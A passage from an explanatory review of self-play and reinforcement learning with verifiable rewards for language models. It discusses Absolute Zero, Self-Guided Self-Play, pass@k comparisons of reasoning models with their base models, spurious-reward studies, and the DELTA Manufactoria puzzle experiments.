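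Each player attempted 12 or 16 puzzles in each phase, so these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practiced on other positions, so the study is only modest evidence that the players learned the concepts. The evidence from the networks is stronger because it includes such a comparison. Schut and colleagues found that practice on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped the networks much less than practice on examples of a concept.

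It is harder to judge how new the ideas were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop. Human players know that trick, but here it prepares a queen sacrifice that brings a long-term positional advantage rather than an immediate gain. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterward. Another concept, which favors space over material, did not transfer. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another afterward.

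Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mostly in how it weighs and combines familiar concepts. They attribute this partly to its objective. Human players choose moves that are safe, win quickly or are awkward for a fallible opponent, whereas AlphaZero trained against itself with no reward for finishing sooner. A model that closely approximated human games would reproduce those habits along with the chess knowledge.

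### One model that sets problems and solves them

Language models have no opponent across a board, so most versions of self-play give a model two jobs: inventing problems and solving them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to do both, with a Python interpreter as the judge. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

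- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** write the program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

The model proposes a deduction or abduction task by looking at some of its earlier tasks and writing a different program with an input. The interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. It discards programs that crash or import forbidden packages, and runs each one twice to check that the result is the same. For induction, the model writes new inputs and a description for an existing program. The solver sees only half of the resulting examples, and its program must also work on the rest, which makes it harder to succeed by memorizing cases.

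A correct solution earns 1. To score a proposal, the solver attempts it several times, and the reward depends on its success rate s:

proposal reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

With eight attempts, for example, a task that the solver gets right once earns the proposer 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The proposer is therefore rewarded most for hard tasks that the solver still gets right at least once. The method has no search, though, so it cannot reinforce an approach that the solver never samples.

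With no human-written training problems, the system raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding. The model's combined average of 50.4% beat the 48.6% scored by the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples.

Training the proposer contributed fairly little. On the general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the combined average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve tasks and prompted it for new ones, the average reached 45.4%. So most of the improvement came from practice on verifiable tasks that the model could already invent.

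### No curated problems, but plenty of human text

The "zero data" in the full title of the Absolute Zero paper applies only to the self-play stage. Zhao and colleagues supplied one example task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that even this was optional. The model then wrote the 256 starter tasks itself, which it could do because it had already learned Python and English from a very large body of human text. Most of the mathematics behind its benchmark gains presumably came from that text too.

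The same procedure gave quite different results depending on what the model had learned in pretraining:

| Starting model | Combined average before | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1% | 53.3% |

The smallest model seemed to plateau after about 200 steps on the coding tasks closest to its training, while the larger models kept improving. The 7B and 14B models started with almost the same average score, but the 14B model gained more, possibly because it already had abilities that rarely showed in a single attempt. This dependence on the base model favors the approximation claim, at least in the broad sense that the base model is one of the things that determine the result.

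In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the human text as well. Two small networks start from random weights. A generator writes programs in a tiny language that can in principle express any computation, and a learner is trained to predict the bytes those programs produce. The generator gets a higher reward when an output pushes the learner's weights in the direction they have moved during recent training. Rewarding difficulty alone would favor random noise, which is hard to predict but gives the learner nothing to learn.

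The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, music and speech improved steadily with more computing power. A comparison learner, trained on programs from a fixed random distribution, improved much more slowly. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner could also reverse strings almost perfectly after seeing enough examples in its input.

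This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model approximates its training data, because the learner got better at predicting human text without training on any. Like AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professionals, the improvement came from structure shared by the generated data and the human data. Cowsik and colleagues did use web text and DNA sequences to choose training settings, so the training was not entirely independent of real-world data. Their models also have fewer than 25 million parameters, and no amount of this training could teach them facts about the world, such as the capital of France.

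### Why language-model self-play levels off

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared the 3B and 7B Absolute Zero coding models with their base models using pass@k. The self-play models scored higher at small k and the base models scored higher at large k, which looks like sharpening. But the base models' lead was not statistically significant, so self-play may have left the range of problems the models can solve about the same.

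Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play cannot give any probability to solutions that the base model gives zero probability. This is true but rules out little, because language models normally give every possible output some probability. The argument does not settle whether self-play can raise a tiny probability far enough to matter in practice, and their experiments cover only two models and one method.

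*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that longer self-play runs often collapse after early gains, and that problems that look new can keep exercising the same few skills. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to the proposer's reward. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty learns to write convoluted problems that are hard but useless for practice.

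The remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide. The experiments used 3,323 fixed target problems in Lean, a programming language in which a compiler checks mathematical proofs. For each unsolved target, a proposer writes a simpler related problem. The Guide, a copy of the starting model, scores how relevant and cleanly stated the new problem is. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty reward, so a hard problem that is irrelevant or badly stated gets little reward. In a run without the Guide, over 80% of the proposed theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B", while with the Guide the share was close to that of the target problems.

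Within 80 rounds, the full method had solved more targets than the projected limit for the best ordinary reinforcement learning run. Bailey and colleagues projected that the full method's own limit would be 7% higher. The method also solved more targets than parallel sampling, which simply draws many attempts. These results suggest that it somewhat expanded what the model could solve, but the count includes every problem solved at any point in the run, so it does not measure the final model's pass@k. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the comparison favors the small model, which had made 1,600 attempts at each target while the large one had made only four.

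*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) steers self-play toward real programming problems. It uses 146 problems that the base model failed to solve in 100 attempts, as did models trained on those problems with ordinary reinforcement learning and a model trained with Absolute Zero. The proposer writes an easier version of one of these problems, then a harder version of that easier one. This raised pass@20 on separate test problems by 2.5% over unguided self-play, and the trained model solved a few of the 146 that no other method had solved. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would still fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, so the base model might have solved some of these problems with more attempts.

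Both remedies bring back human guidance. GASP uses human-written problems as its targets. Self-Guided Self-Play also starts from human problems, and it relies on the Guide to judge whether a theorem looks natural, which the model learned to do largely from human mathematics. The researchers refined the Guide's instructions by repeatedly checking the generated problems for flaws.

### Which features of Go carry over

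| Feature | Go | Self-play in Python or Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rules | Yes | Yes, for running programs and checking proofs |
| Cheap, exact reward | Yes, the winner of the game | Yes, for a solution; no, for the worth of a problem |
| Opponent or task of suitable difficulty | Automatic, since the opponent is the same program | The proposer has to create it |
| Search that produces better training targets | 1,600 simulations per move | Absent from the systems described here |
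| Options at each step | At most 362 | The model's whole vocabulary |
| Volume of experience | 4.9 million games in three days | 6.3 million outputs in the longest Self-Guided Self-Play run |

Each of AlphaGo Zero's games supplied an improved target at every move, whereas a failed proof supplies a single verdict on the whole attempt. This is now a bigger difference than the number of attempts. Search could in principle narrow it, and the strongest theorem provers do use elaborate search when solving problems. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, combines search with reinforcement learning in Lean.

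The lack of a built-in goal is harder to fix. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that self-play is well defined in Go because the rules specify the legal actions and the objective. A program that beats a stronger copy of itself also makes progress toward the aim of the game, but solving a harder problem that it invented may not bring a language model closer to useful mathematics, because the Lean compiler accepts pointless theorems as readily as important ones.

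*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which the process could still continue. It represents theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected and the proposer moves through it by a suitable random walk, the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially. The paper also proposes a diversity measure to keep the proposer from generating artificially complex theorems. The proof assumes that the trained prover can prove theorems close to those it has already learned to prove. For a language model, whether this assumption holds depends on how much training on one problem raises the success rate on the next.

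## Reasoning models compared with their base models over many attempts

A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers, and developers usually train it with RLVR. In principle, this training could move the model far from what its base model learned from people. The main evidence that it stays close comes from giving both models hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems. If RLVR only raises the probability of answers the base model can already produce, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts increases.

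Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models catch up with the reasoning models trained from them over many attempts, and usually overtake them.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly compared four base models with versions that other researchers had trained. Three of the base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the fourth was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Those researchers had used GRPO to train the models on grade-school and competition problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

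Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. On most benchmarks, the models had 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem.

The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models improved faster with more attempts and overtook them on every benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. Two stronger reasoning models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started as much as 30 points ahead on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but their base models also passed them with enough attempts. Results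 were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed. So the base model's results are a good guide to which problems the trained model can solve, as a defender of the wider approximation claim would expect.

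### What longer training changed

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 competition problems and keeping 821 others for testing. They used 128 problems per step, with eight attempts at each, and no KL penalty.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
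| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On new problems, pass@1 rose only about three points and pass@256 fell by more than four. By step 450 the model had gone through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, so part of the drop in pass@256 may come from ordinary overfitting to a small training set.

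The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including GRPO and PPO, and compared each trained model's pass@1 with the base model's pass@256, which they treat as a rough ceiling. All six fell more than 40 points short on the new problems, but only 21 to 23 points short on the easier MATH500. The narrowing also varied. At pass@256, the models trained with three of the six algorithms slightly exceeded the base model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500.

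Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight raised pass@128, although this run was shorter. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This closed only some of the performance gap between the two models, so reduced variety is only part of the explanation.

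### Similar solutions, and the contrast with distillation

Because two models can solve the same problem in different ways, Yue and colleagues compared the solutions themselves by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean the text was less likely under the model.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random. For each problem, they sampled 16 solutions from the 7B base model, 16 from its trained version and eight from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities under the base model similar to the lower perplexities of the base model's own solutions. They conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate such solutions itself.

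The test can't support so strong a conclusion, because it covers only two problems and because averaging over tokens can hide a single very improbable step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token adds only 0.0138 nats to the average, which raises the perplexity by 1.4%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write it.

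Distillation provides a more persuasive comparison. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by its much stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model scored well above Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, while Oat-Zero-7B, which started from the same base model but learned from reward, did not. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in the range of problems a model can solve. The result also fits the difference between the two gradients, since a dataset can supply text that the learner would hardly ever sample.

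### Problems gained and problems lost

Average scores can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the models' successes problem by problem. In its October 2026 revision, a problem counts as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the base model did.

The main example in *The Invisible Leash?* is ProRL, a family of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. Their base model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. ProRL's developers periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model and took other measures to keep the outputs varied. Four of these developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so the paper partly assesses their own method.

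| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 7% of the problems its base model could solve, the 7B models lost 2% to 3%, and the 14B models lost about 1%. Larger models may lose a smaller share, but the models also differed in training method and number of attempts. OLMo made 256 attempts at each problem, while the others made between 1,024 and 8,192. OLMo gained the most, perhaps because its starting model left many more of the mathematics problems unsolved.

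Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model has a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve the problem within 8,192 attempts about 63% of the time, so two identical models would get different results nearly half the time. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the gap between 175 and 48, though it may explain some of the 48.

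The losses also show that the trained model differs from the base model reweighted by reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, the KL formula makes every correct answer to a problem more likely by the same factor. Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove that pass@k then cannot fall for any k. Actual training departs from this formula. The paper does not isolate the cause, but it is probably that each update relies on a few samples and changes weights that all problems share, so training on one problem can make the model worse at another.

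The losses built up gradually in one run that the researchers tracked from start to finish. They trained the same distilled 1.5B base model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of Olympiad problems gained fell from 13 to 5, and the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model solved more problems than its base model partway through training but fewer by the end.

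### Large gains within the base model's reach

Sharpening can still greatly improve a model in practice. In a graph coloring puzzle, the model has to color the points of a network so that linked points have different colors. On a hard version, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles on its first attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting the legs in a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model solved 4%, but within 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

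In a few tasks, ProRL still led the base model at the largest number of attempts. For graphs of 20 points, it solved every puzzle within eight attempts, whereas the base model had solved 90% after 4,096. Wu, Xuan and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have learned to combine skills that the base model had but used unreliably, or that it may simply follow the required answer format more consistently. Because ProRL had trained on puzzles from this collection, the researchers tried to reduce the effect of format by rewriting prompts and cleaning up the base model's answers before checking them.

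The final answers also became less varied. Across five mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats. Its choices of individual tokens became slightly less predictable over the same training, so the model varied its wording more even though it gave the same answer more often.

A separate experiment compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset.

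| Benchmark | Base model, pass@256 | Supervised, pass@256 | DAPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| Olympiad | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

Supervised training kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. But DAPO scored higher on a single attempt at Minerva, 40.8% to 36.0%. Both methods used the same problems, but supervised training also had written solutions to imitate. The experiment therefore supports the contrast between reward and distillation, and it shows that the base model could have learned to solve more problems than it did with DAPO.

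### Random rewards and a single example

If training mainly brings out what a base model can already do, the reward may not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

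| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model commonly gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen at random produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which suggests that the gain depended on something Qwen had learned in pretraining.

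Shao and colleagues identified one such habit. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with the spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code to at least 90%. Starting the model's answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any reinforcement learning. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model was worse at mathematics when it wrote code.

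Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much a large change in a token's probability can count. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so random rewards alone should push every kind of answer up and down equally on average. Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but one at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, and a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for very likely ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Without clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably, and some runs improved or declined by chance.

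Training on a single problem can also work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on one problem, and tried this with many problems. With one of them, the model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included it. Another problem that worked well was about wind pressure on a sail. Its official answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong, and the base model already gave the more accurate 12.7 in most attempts.

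Whichever of the two problems it trained on, the model learned to solve it almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving for more than 1,000 further steps. Eventually its solutions to the training problem mixed correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems stayed readable. A single problem can't contain the mathematics needed for 500 others, so the model must have learned most of that mathematics earlier. Wang and colleagues also found that part of the improvement came from fixing the format of the answers.

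Gains like these partly reflect how poorly the base model performs under a particular prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the random-reward experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should count as improving reasoning only if it at least beats the easier alternative of showing the base model a few worked examples.

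### Benchmarks that the base model may remember

Another explanation is that Qwen was trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It reproduced none of the problems from a benchmark published after its release.

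The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them, random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. With correct rewards, the trained model's average score exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the base model. This is not a pass@16 result, because the reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right number. Still, it suggests that informative rewards can do more than bring back memorized answers.

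Contamination also affects how to read the crossing curves, because a base model that has memorized a benchmark may recall answers it could not work out. This concern is plausible for MATH500 but weaker for Minerva, where Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of the problems. They did not test the 32B model behind the 9-point gap.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) questions why, if the model had already stored the answers, its initial accuracy was so limited, and how incorrect rewards could unlock them. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither contamination nor clipping is enough to explain the gains from random rewards. They report such gains in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal. Clipping made outputs more predictable, but that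 alone did not improve accuracy. They also cite other researchers' experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on questions made of meaningless tokens. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem. A prompt can therefore evoke a useful behavior even when neither the question nor the reward contains any mathematics, and random updates sometimes strengthen that behavior.

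As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the explanation as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Shao and colleagues now favor clipping as the explanation, and the February 2026 revision of their paper says that Qwen's gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". These findings do not show that correct rewards are equally uninformative. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, correct rewards did clearly better than random, wrong-answer and other weak rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

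### What "already in the base model" means

Yue and colleagues write that the trained models' reasoning paths are already present in the base model. Taken literally, this claim is nearly trivial, because a language model gives every finite text a positive probability, even if its weights are random, so every finite text lies within its formal support. Experiments can test only practical support, which depends on the sampling settings and the number of attempts. For example, excluding the least likely tokens prevents the model from writing some texts that it otherwise could.

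The number of attempts can determine whether a reasoning model appears to solve problems that its base model can't. On a set of dice puzzles in *The Invisible Leash?*, ProRL solved every puzzle within 32 attempts. The base model solved 10% within 32 attempts, 48% within 1,024 and 100% within 8,192. A study that stopped at 1,024 would have reported a large expansion in the set of solvable puzzles, even though the base model could solve them all with more attempts. Even 8,192 failures in a row don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since its success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

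Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but point out that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024, which is practical to run. That is a good reply, but it makes the claim about how much computation a solution takes. Someone with an unsolved problem and no answer checker would also have to find the one correct solution among a thousand.

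### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Guessing is a more serious problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. Base models don't guess uniformly, but a correct answer among 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues reply that in programming, where the curves also cross, a guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests. For mathematics, they read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found valid solutions from the base model for five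 of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of six. These checks show that the base model's successes are not all luck, but they cover only a few problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored the reasoning on a larger scale. Its measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge every solution several times.

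With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. Memorization can't explain the AIME 2025 result, because that test is newer than the base model. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon produced correct solutions too, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

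Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.6. Attempts with correct reasoning score above this on average and those with flawed reasoning score below it, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more common. This works as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. They acknowledge that it can fail when a model has learned a faulty shortcut that gives the right answer.

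Wen and colleagues' result is good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates what base models can do on AIME. But it comes from one pair of models and depends on an automatic judge, which they checked by hand only on selected cases. The judge was distilled from a reasoning model, so it may favor long, explicit solutions and mark terse ones as incomplete.

Minerva remains the strongest mathematical evidence of narrowing, since its free-form answers are hard to guess and the 7B Qwen models showed little sign of having memorized it. But it also contains many physics problems, and the reasoning models' reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. The base model's lead on Minerva may therefore partly reflect how that training affects abilities it did not target.

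### Small models and short runs

These results may not carry over to frontier training. The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and most have between 1 and 14 billion. The longest run by Yue and colleagues produced about 460,000 outputs, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million produced in training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model. Frontier laboratories also train models as agents that receive feedback over many turns, whereas the mathematics models here wrote one answer and received one grade.

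Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and think that better exploration, continued scaling and interaction over many turns could change the result. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, they argue, a language model has so many possible outputs that it needs pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding. But that pretraining also keeps it from trying very different solutions, and most attempts that stray far from it are nonsense and earn no reward. If they are right, what a model learned earlier should affect what reinforcement learning can add, which researchers can test by controlling the earlier training.

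ProRL partly tests whether longer training is enough to expand the set of problems a model can solve, and it still lost more solvable problems than it gained. But it has only 1.5 billion parameters, and its base model could already solve most of the evaluation problems, which left little room for gains. Puzzles that the base model never solves would test expansion better.

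## Training on puzzles the base model never solves

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a benchmark that includes puzzles no model can have seen in pretraining. On one set of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model found no complete solution in 128 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved nearly all the puzzles. Rewarding complete solutions was not enough to get training started, so the result also depended on what else the researchers supplied.

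### A factory that recognizes BRRR

The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape with a sequence of colors, such as red, blue, blue (RBB), and the factory must let the robot through only if its tape meets a condition. Solutions to the original game existed only as pictures on old websites. Sun and colleagues invented a text syntax for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read a solution in this form. The prompt explains the syntax and gives a short example.

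Programs mostly combine two kinds of instruction. A puller removes the first color from the tape and sends the robot to a next step that depends on that color. A painter adds a color to the end of the tape. A robot that hits a dead end or loops forever counts as rejected.

In the family of puzzles called HAS, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given run of colors, and no others. Suppose the run is BRRR. The usual solution is a state machine, which remembers how much of the pattern it has just read. Sun and colleagues print a failed answer from the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and a successful one from the trained model. Both plan a state machine, but the two programs treat the tape BRBRRR differently:

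| Next color | Starting model's program | Trained model's program |
|---|---|---|
| B | Has matched B | Has matched B |
| R | Has matched BR | Has matched BR |
| B | Rejects the robot | Goes back to having matched B |
| R | – | Has matched BR |
| R | – | Has matched BRR |
| R | – | Accepts the robot |

The starting model's program stops at the first color that breaks the pattern. It also lacks the keyword that marks a step as a puller, so the model had trouble with the new syntax as well as the logic. The trained model's program never rejects a robot outright. If the pattern doesn't appear, the robot circles forever once its tape is empty, which counts as a rejection under the rules.

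### Partial credit, a plateau and a jump

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles and kept 100 others for testing. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each. To score a program, they ran it on a set of test tapes. They tried three kinds of training:

1. **Pass/fail reward from the start.** A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training stalled, because groups in which every attempt fails give no signal.
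2. **Reward for each test passed.** This gave the model something to learn from, but progress leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
3. **Pass/fail reward after partial credit.** The researchers took the model from the second kind of training and switched it to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then the share rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

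They call the jump grokking, a term for networks that suddenly generalize after a long period without visible progress.

Partial credit probably leveled off because a wrong program can still pass many tests. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is correct. The pass/fail reward gives such programs no credit, but it only helps once the model occasionally writes a complete solution.

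The model may have found some complete solutions during the plateau. At 768 programs per step, it produced about 346,000 programs in 450 steps, so a success rate of just 0.01% would have yielded about 35 solutions. The starting model's success rate was probably lower than that. If it attempted each of the 100 test puzzles 128 times, it failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was below about 0.023% at 95% confidence. The stall under pass/fail reward suggests that the rate was much lower.

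Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. When they added up to three of the model's earlier successes to later groups, the jump came sooner, but the model then took longer to reach full accuracy. When they also showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue its answer, the jump again came sooner, but training was less stable.

### Stepping stones that help and stepping stones that don't

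Partial credit failed on a harder family called PREPEND, in which the factory must put given colors at the front of the tape. Painters only add to the end, so one solution is to move the whole original tape behind the new colors, one color at a time. The model's score on individual tests rose modestly and then leveled off, and it never wrote a complete solution.

Easier puzzles can replace partial credit if they resemble the target. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. The task in REGEX is to determine whether a tape matches a pattern of repeated colors. In COMPR, the colors represent binary digits, and the task is to determine whether the number is large enough. The two families are about equally difficult, but only REGEX led to near-complete mastery of HAS. Sun and colleagues attribute this to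 REGEX and HAS both involving pattern matching.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found something similar in a maze-like task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters received a list of links between numbered points and had to find the route from a center to the end of one branch. With ten branches of ten points each, it never succeeded during ordinary reinforcement learning. Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed. Two of them score a step by completing the answer several times from there and checking how often the result is correct, so if no completion succeeds, every step scores zero. DELTA's partial credit avoids this problem because a wrong program can still earn some reward by passing some of the tests.

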